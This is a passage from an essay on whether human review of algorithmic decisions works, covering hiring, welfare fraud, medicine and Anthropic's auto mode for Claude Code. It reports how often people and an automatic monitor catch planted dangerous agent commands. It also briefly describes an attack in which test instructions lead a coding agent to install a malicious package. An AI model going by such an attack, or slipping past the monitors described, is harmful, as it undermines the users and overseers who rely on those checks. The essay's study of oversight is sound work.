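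The person being scored may know something that the score does not reflect. She may have misread a question, or the form may have cut off her answer. Software can give her a box to explain this, but Michigan's fraud questionnaire shows that collecting an answer does not ensure that anyone considers it.

Reasons let the person affected by a decision find mistakes and decide whether to challenge it. They do not have to come from a human. A student rejected under Texas A&M's admission threshold knows the complete reason. A secret formula like SCHUFA's denies people reasons, but a hiring manager can also refuse to explain a decision or say only that someone was "not a good fit".

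Making exceptions is harder to automate than giving reasons, because nobody can list in advance every fact that should change a decision. Someone has to recognise a new one when it appears, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. The need for exceptions is therefore a better argument for keeping a human reviewer than the need for reasons. But the evidence that experts choose their exceptions well is poor, and confident, articulate applicants may be the most likely to get one.

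A human decision-maker can still deny someone all of this, as the bail hearings and Cigna's batch denials show. If dignity is the reason for the right, the law has to guarantee a hearing that can change the result, and requiring a human to take part does not guarantee one.

### The critics of oversight rules

Some researchers argue that weak oversight rules do harm. Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do the checking these policies rely on. Yet the promise of a human check answers the public's objections to a faulty system, so an agency can adopt the system without fixing it. Green concludes that the policies create "a loophole", as quoted in *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026).

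If the Michigan agency had kept the examiner that its consultants proposed, it could have told claimants that a person reviewed every finding of fraud, even while the averaging rule continued to produce false findings of fraud.

Green's first step is too broad if it applies to every task. The hotline workers in Allegheny County often noticed when a fault had made a risk score too low, and people who were better than the AI at a task tended to gain from working with it. His second step still holds, because few agencies measure whether their own reviewers catch errors. He proposes that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm. This requirement would delay some useful systems, and it would not apply to existing human decisions, which may be worse.

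The anthropologist Madeleine Elish is more concerned with what happens to the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that an operator who takes the blame for a failure becomes what she calls a "moral crumple zone", protecting the technology and the company behind it much as a car's crumple zone protects the passengers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots had to take over in an emergency, which people do badly.

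The warehouse clerk is in a milder version of this position. Under the GDPR, the employer is responsible for how it uses the applicant's data, so the applicant would bring her claim against the employer. But the employer's records show that the clerk rejected her, and if the rejection turns out to be discriminatory, a manager can blame the clerk for not reading the file. The clerk's click may also help the employer argue that Article 22 never applied. If that argument succeeds, the applicant would lose some of her rights because of the click, even though the clerk had no time to protect her interests.

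Wilson and colleagues call this wording "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They trace the "loop" to diagrams of remotely controlled machines, in which sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back. A rejected application has no such return path. The phrase "in the loop" is also ambiguous, because someone "kept in the loop" by a colleague only receives information, while a person in a control loop is expected to act.

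Wilson and colleagues point out that an organisation may have less to explain if it claims to have a human in the loop, because some of the GDPR's rights to information apply only to solely automated decisions. But they overstate this when they describe the whole right of access as limited in this way. A job applicant can always ask for the personal data that the employer holds about her, though she may lose the explanation of the system's logic.

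*Humanwashing* is an argument about language and does not measure how often companies mislead people with the phrase "human in the loop". Its practical advice to readers is to ask, when an organisation says that a human is in the loop, what effect that person has on the decisions and what evidence there is for it.

### Time, authority and information

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts much of this criticism but argues that review can work under the right conditions. It offers *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law. Its conditions are close to those that Faas and colleagues cite, but it focuses more on what the employer must do to meet them.

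The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. The European Data Protection Supervisor compares checking whether a photograph shows someone driving, which may take a moment, with judging whether the driver has broken the law, which requires thought. A single legal minimum review time would therefore be too long for some tasks and too short for others.

Staff may have formal authority to override an algorithm but little practical ability to do so. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

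Reviewers' intentions also depend on their employer. The EDPS describes experiments in which 1,400 hiring and lending professionals received recommendations, some from an AI designed to be fair and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair AI, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Giving the warehouse clerk more time might achieve little if her manager judges her by how quickly she fills vacancies.

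Under the EDPS's suggestions, the clerk could read the answers and record her own opinion before seeing the score. Her training could include cases in which the software was wrong, and research suggests that such training reduces automation bias. A second person could judge some applications independently. The EDPS also recommends that an organisation presume the tool is deciding, and oversee it accordingly, when staff rely heavily on its suggestions. If the law adopted that presumption, a ten-second click would no longer help the employer avoid Article 22.

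Most of the examples in the guidance are failures, which are good evidence that review fails without these conditions but weaker evidence that it works when they are met. The EDPS also agrees with Green that human oversight cannot make up for a defective system, and it recommends regular outside audits of both the reviewers and the software. One such audit found that Spanish police followed a domestic-violence risk tool in 95% of cases, but that rate alone does not show whether they were checking it.

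Airport security already tests its reviewers with planted cases. Software inserts fictional threats into the X-ray images of real bags and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. An employer could similarly plant 50 strong applications with deliberately low scores. If the clerk rejected nearly all of them, the employer would know that its human review was not protecting good applicants from wrongly low scores.

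## Why organisations remove the human reviewer

An employer might plant test applications, find that a clerk who spends ten seconds on each one catches nothing, and allow five minutes instead. The review would probably improve, but the employer would lose much of the speed it bought the software for. Suppose a person needs 20 minutes to assess an application and the software needs 1. With a 5-minute check, each application takes 6 minutes, which is about 3.3 times as fast as a person working without the software, compared with 20 times as fast if the check is removed.

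| Results that a person checks | Average minutes per case | Speed compared with a person alone |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 3.3 times |
| One in five | 2 | 10 times |
| One in ten | 1.5 | 13.3 times |
| None | 1 | 20 times |

Faster software hardly helps an employer that checks everything. If a task takes 20 minutes by hand and checking the software's work takes 5 minutes, cutting the software's time from a minute to one second would still make the work less than 4 times as fast as doing it by hand. Without the check, it would be 1,200 times as fast.

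These multiples can exaggerate what the employer gains by dropping the check. Assessing 900 applications by hand takes 300 hours. With the software and a check, the clerk needs 75 hours, so the employer saves 225 hours while keeping the check and could save at most 75 more by dropping it.

Human review is a bigger obstacle when the amount of work can grow. Ten copies of an AI system could produce 600 results an hour, but one clerk could check only 12 of them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, which promotes a feature of the company's coding assistant, Claude Code, calls human review of every command "the bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

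Five minutes may also be too short for a real check. Relins and Birks (2026) make this argument in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, which discusses police use of general-purpose AI, meaning systems like ChatGPT that attempt any task a user can describe. An officer who receives a risk score can add facts the software didn't have, but one who receives a summary of a case file can't tell what it leaves out without reading the file. If reading the file takes 20 minutes, the checked summary takes 21, and the police would have been quicker without the AI. Relins and Birks conclude that the promised automation is "achievable only to the extent that human oversight is relaxed".

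Relins and Birks's paper is a preprint, and they did not time any officers. Their conclusion is too strong for outputs that are easier to check than to produce, since an officer can compare a quotation with the witness statement in seconds. It holds better for omissions. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, software cut reading by 44% while a radiologist still read every mammogram. But that software did one narrow task, and Relins and Birks accept that people can oversee such tools.

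They also describe how the pressure to remove the reviewer grows after an organisation adopts AI. By then it has spent the money, its staff depend on the system, and its leaders have publicly promised savings. A UK government review put the unrealised savings from fully digitising public services at more than £45 billion a year. A police force whose budget already assumes a share of those savings will be short of money if its officers spend the saved time checking the system's output.

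### Approval fatigue

A reviewer who approves nearly everything looks redundant to whoever pays for the review, and routine approval also makes the reviewer less attentive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses this "approval fatigue" in people who supervise AI agents. An agent is a program that works through a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, and may ask permission before a step. The person who answers usually wants the task finished, and each request delays their work.

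According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so even careful users would approve most of them. But users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands, although they may reject some plans as a matter of taste. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

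To test whether people read the requests, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. In each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though it never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these two rates come from different people.

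Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second program checks each action and blocks risky ones. It blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed. Adding a tester after the automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89% to 89.6%.

The testers may have been less careful than developers at work, because they had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also sells the product it tested. The experiment measured how many dangerous commands each kind of reviewer caught, but not how many harmless ones each would wrongly block. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, agrees that people stop reading such requests, but he wants more outside confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He describes an attack he doubts auto mode could stop, in which the instructions for running a test tell the agent to install a malicious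 package.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A program now reviews each command in place of the user. If the program blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the user goes back to making the decisions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Many users no longer approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had switched from approving steps to watching and stepping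 in, which is a move from human in the loop to human on the loop.

The interruptions are weak evidence that users watch carefully. In 17% of them, the user stopped Claude Code because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 7% because they already had the help they needed. In 32%, the user interrupted to correct it or supply missing technical context. An agent that runs without approvals may also work for longer in each turn, which gives the user more time to interrupt.

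Human review can also shrink as tasks become more complex. In Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Organisations may therefore do the least checking on tasks with the most steps.

Approval fatigue could also make the software worse. Developers often train models on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, models trained on those approvals will produce more of it, and reviewers will find it even easier to approve without reading. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility but have not measured it.

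### Loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem with industrial automation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to step in when something goes wrong. Those are the hardest moments, and the operator is less prepared for them without the practice that the routine work provided.

In medicine, Sánchez found only one study that directly measured whether doctors performed worse without AI after getting used to it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared only examinations the doctors did without the software.

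| | Three months before AI arrived | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Share in which the doctor found a precancerous growth | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The 95% interval for the drop in detection rates runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told The Hospitalist. The researchers suggested that constant help makes doctors less motivated and less focused, according to Scientific American, but detection rates alone cannot show why performance fell.

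AI may not have caused the drop in detection rates. Nobody randomly assigned the doctors to work with AI, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. The drop was larger in centres that started with higher rates. That could be partly chance, because a centre that has just had three unusually good months will probably do worse in the next three anyway.

A newer Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

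| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the start. But the results for the experienced doctors are also compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors had gained nothing from the software, so they may not have come to rely on it. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to say much about any of those three.

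AI might even help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded from the records of six doctors that training with detection software improved their later colonoscopies. All three studies are about finding growths on a screen, and a doctor who stops making diagnoses or writing treatment plans may lose more skill than they suggest, or less.

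If reviewers do lose skill, they become easier to remove. They catch a smaller share of the machine's errors, so any later comparison will favour the machine. Removal also becomes harder to reverse, because an organisation whose staff have only approved AI output has nobody who can do the work when the system fails.

### The competition argument

An organisation that values its reviewers may still feel unable to keep them. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition will push companies and armed forces to hand more decisions to AI and to favour systems with fewer restraints. Applied to reviewers, the argument runs as follows:

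1. Human review costs time and money.
2. An organisation that drops it can therefore charge less or work faster.
3. Customers or funders reward low prices and speed, and they don't punish the extra errors enough to cancel the advantage.
4. Organisations that keep their reviewers must copy their rivals or lose ground.
5. Reviewers therefore disappear, even from organisations that would prefer to keep them.

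Almost any real review costs money, but whether customers would notice the saving from removing it depends on how much of the price it accounts for. Agarwal and colleagues put a radiologist's time at about $10 per patient. Removing that from a $500 scan would cut the price by 2%, which few patients would notice. Doctronic charges $4 for a prescription renewal, so a doctor's review at $10 would cost more than twice what the patient pays. Competition should therefore lead organisations to remove reviewers first from cheap decisions that they make in large numbers.

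Some evidence suggests that removing the human reviewer speeds up work. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. But those users may already have been more productive, and more changes do not necessarily make better software.

The third premise is the weakest, because how well it holds varies widely between fields. A patient cannot tell whether software has missed damage in her retina, so she may well choose the cheaper exam. University applicants, by contrast, do not choose a school by how cheaply it reads their essays. The University of Michigan pays human readers about $4 per application and shows no sign of losing applicants as a result.

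Practice also varies within software development, where AI agents are most common. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners. One, who works on driver-assistance systems, aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. Another works in a government ministry where 94% of staff use generative AI every day while officials are still writing the policies. Bosch and colleagues found no path that all the organisations were following. The interviews took place over two months in 2026, so the organisations could still become more alike.

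Some organisations remove reviewers even when they face no competition. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, had no rivals but let software make fraud findings. The cost of review is enough to explain such cases. Competition is needed to explain the removal only in organisations that would keep their reviewers if their rivals did too.

### Liability, insurers, professions and the public

Making companies pay for their errors should weaken the third premise, because errors then cost them money even if customers don't notice. But a company pays only for errors that lead to a successful claim. In the earlier example of a machine with a 5% error rate, review cost about $1,700 for each error it prevented. If each error does $20,000 of harm but only one in 20 leads to full compensation, the company pays an average of $1,000 per error. It therefore saves money by dropping the review, even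 though the review prevents far more harm than it costs.

Insurance can make it easier to remove the reviewer, because a company insured against an AI's mistakes no longer risks ruin from one bad case. Doctronic found malpractice cover for its AI before launching in Utah. Insurers could also discourage removal by refusing to cover unreviewed decisions or charging more for them. An insurer with several years of claims could set a price that reflects the AI's real error rate, but new systems have no such record yet.

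Professional bodies can object to removing the human reviewer. Doctors, for example, have medical expertise and also an interest in keeping the work. How much power a professional body has depends on the law, and Utah's medical board, for instance, could only advise.

Public anger has changed some systems, though often after people had been harmed, as in Michigan. The University of North Carolina changed its admissions website in response to complaints but kept the software. People can complain only about systems they have heard of.

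A law that requires review from every competitor addresses the fourth premise, because no company puts itself at a disadvantage by keeping its reviewers. A company may still compete by making the review cheaper, as Cigna did when its doctors signed denials in bulk. Where the law requires a human reviewer, competition is therefore more likely to make the review nominal than to remove the reviewer.

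*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a deeper doubt about all these counter-pressures, arguing that companies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and voters. As AI takes over more of what people do, institutions have less reason to listen to them, and the change in one part of society weakens resistance in the others. For example, a professional body has less leverage when hospitals no longer need its members. This is a forecast about whole societies that current cases can't confirm, though courts and newspapers did still force changes in Michigan and Australia.

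### Removal after a test and removal to save money

An organisation may remove a reviewer because tests show that the reviewer makes decisions worse, because the review is expensive, or for both reasons. In each case it will probably announce that the AI performs as well as its staff, so its records from before the decision are better evidence of its reasons than the announcement.

If an organisation removed the reviewer because of test results, it should have a dated test plan with a pass mark that the system could have failed. The trial of the diabetic eye exam had such a plan. The test should compare the AI alone with the AI plus a reviewer, on cases with known answers. The organisation should also have a plan to keep measuring performance after the removal, and a level of error at which it will bring the reviewer back.

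If an organisation removed the human reviewer to cut costs, its earliest documents on the decision will probably be about savings. In 2014, for example, Cigna estimated how much it would save by adding a nerve test to its list of procedures flagged for automatic denial. A budget that cuts the reviewers' salaries before anyone has seen the AI system's test results is also strong evidence of a cost motive.

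Caseload records matter because an organisation can overload its reviewers before testing them. If a hospital raises a doctor's load from 12 refills an hour to 400 and then finds that the doctor catches almost no errors, the finding is accurate, but only for a doctor who has nine seconds per refill. The hospital should have compared the AI with a doctor who had five minutes per refill. If it can't afford that doctor, it should say that it is removing the review because of cost.

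Anthropic had both motives for introducing auto mode. It first tested the feature for several months and published numbers that could have embarrassed it. It also wanted users to be able to leave the agent working for hours. The tests compared auto mode with people clicking through dozens of approval requests, a weak kind of review that the product itself had created. The results are good evidence for replacing that review, but they don't show how auto mode would compare with a person who checks ten important actions a day.

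### Remedies for weak review

Mitchell and colleagues list more than a dozen methods for keeping reviewers alert. They drew the list from research on automation and added a few ideas of their own, but they did not test the methods on people supervising AI agents. The evidence for the main ones is mostly indirect.

An organisation can test whether reviewers are paying attention by planting errors, as Anthropic did in its experiment. It must make sure that a planted error can't take effect if the reviewer approves it. It also needs to plant enough errors to estimate catch rates reliably. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 could have a true catch rate from about 27% to 73%, so small tests are better for judging a whole team than for ranking its members. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the results in performance reviews.

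Asking reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer prevents the answer from influencing them and leaves a record of real disagreements. Virginia Tech's essay scoring does this if its readers score each essay without seeing the AI's number. This takes longer because the reviewer has to do the whole task. Requiring a 20-minute independent judgment in one case out of ten, and a 5-minute check in the rest, would bring the average in the opening example to 7.5 minutes, which is still 2.7 times as fast as working by hand.

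Rotation means moving reviewers between tasks, or having them regularly do the work without AI. Breaks could help, since refusals fell from 17% to 5% during Anthropic's sessions, but the company did not test them. The colonoscopy studies do not show whether regular unassisted work preserves skill. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell while they were still doing some examinations without AI, so a little practice may not be enough.

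An organisation can also ask reviewers to make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but 3% of single commands, which suggests that people engage more with a decision that is worth their attention. The organisation then has to know in advance which decisions deserve review. Relins and Birks give the example of an AI summary of a police incident, which looks like routine paperwork, but a supervisor may use it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety.

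Capping caseloads is the simplest remedy and probably the most expensive. At 5 minutes a case, one reviewer can check 96 cases in an eight-hour day without a break. If the software produces 960 cases a day, the organisation needs at least ten reviewers, or it must decide openly which cases nobody will check. Without a cap, it can give all 960 to one person, who would have 30 seconds for each, and still report that a human reviewed every case.
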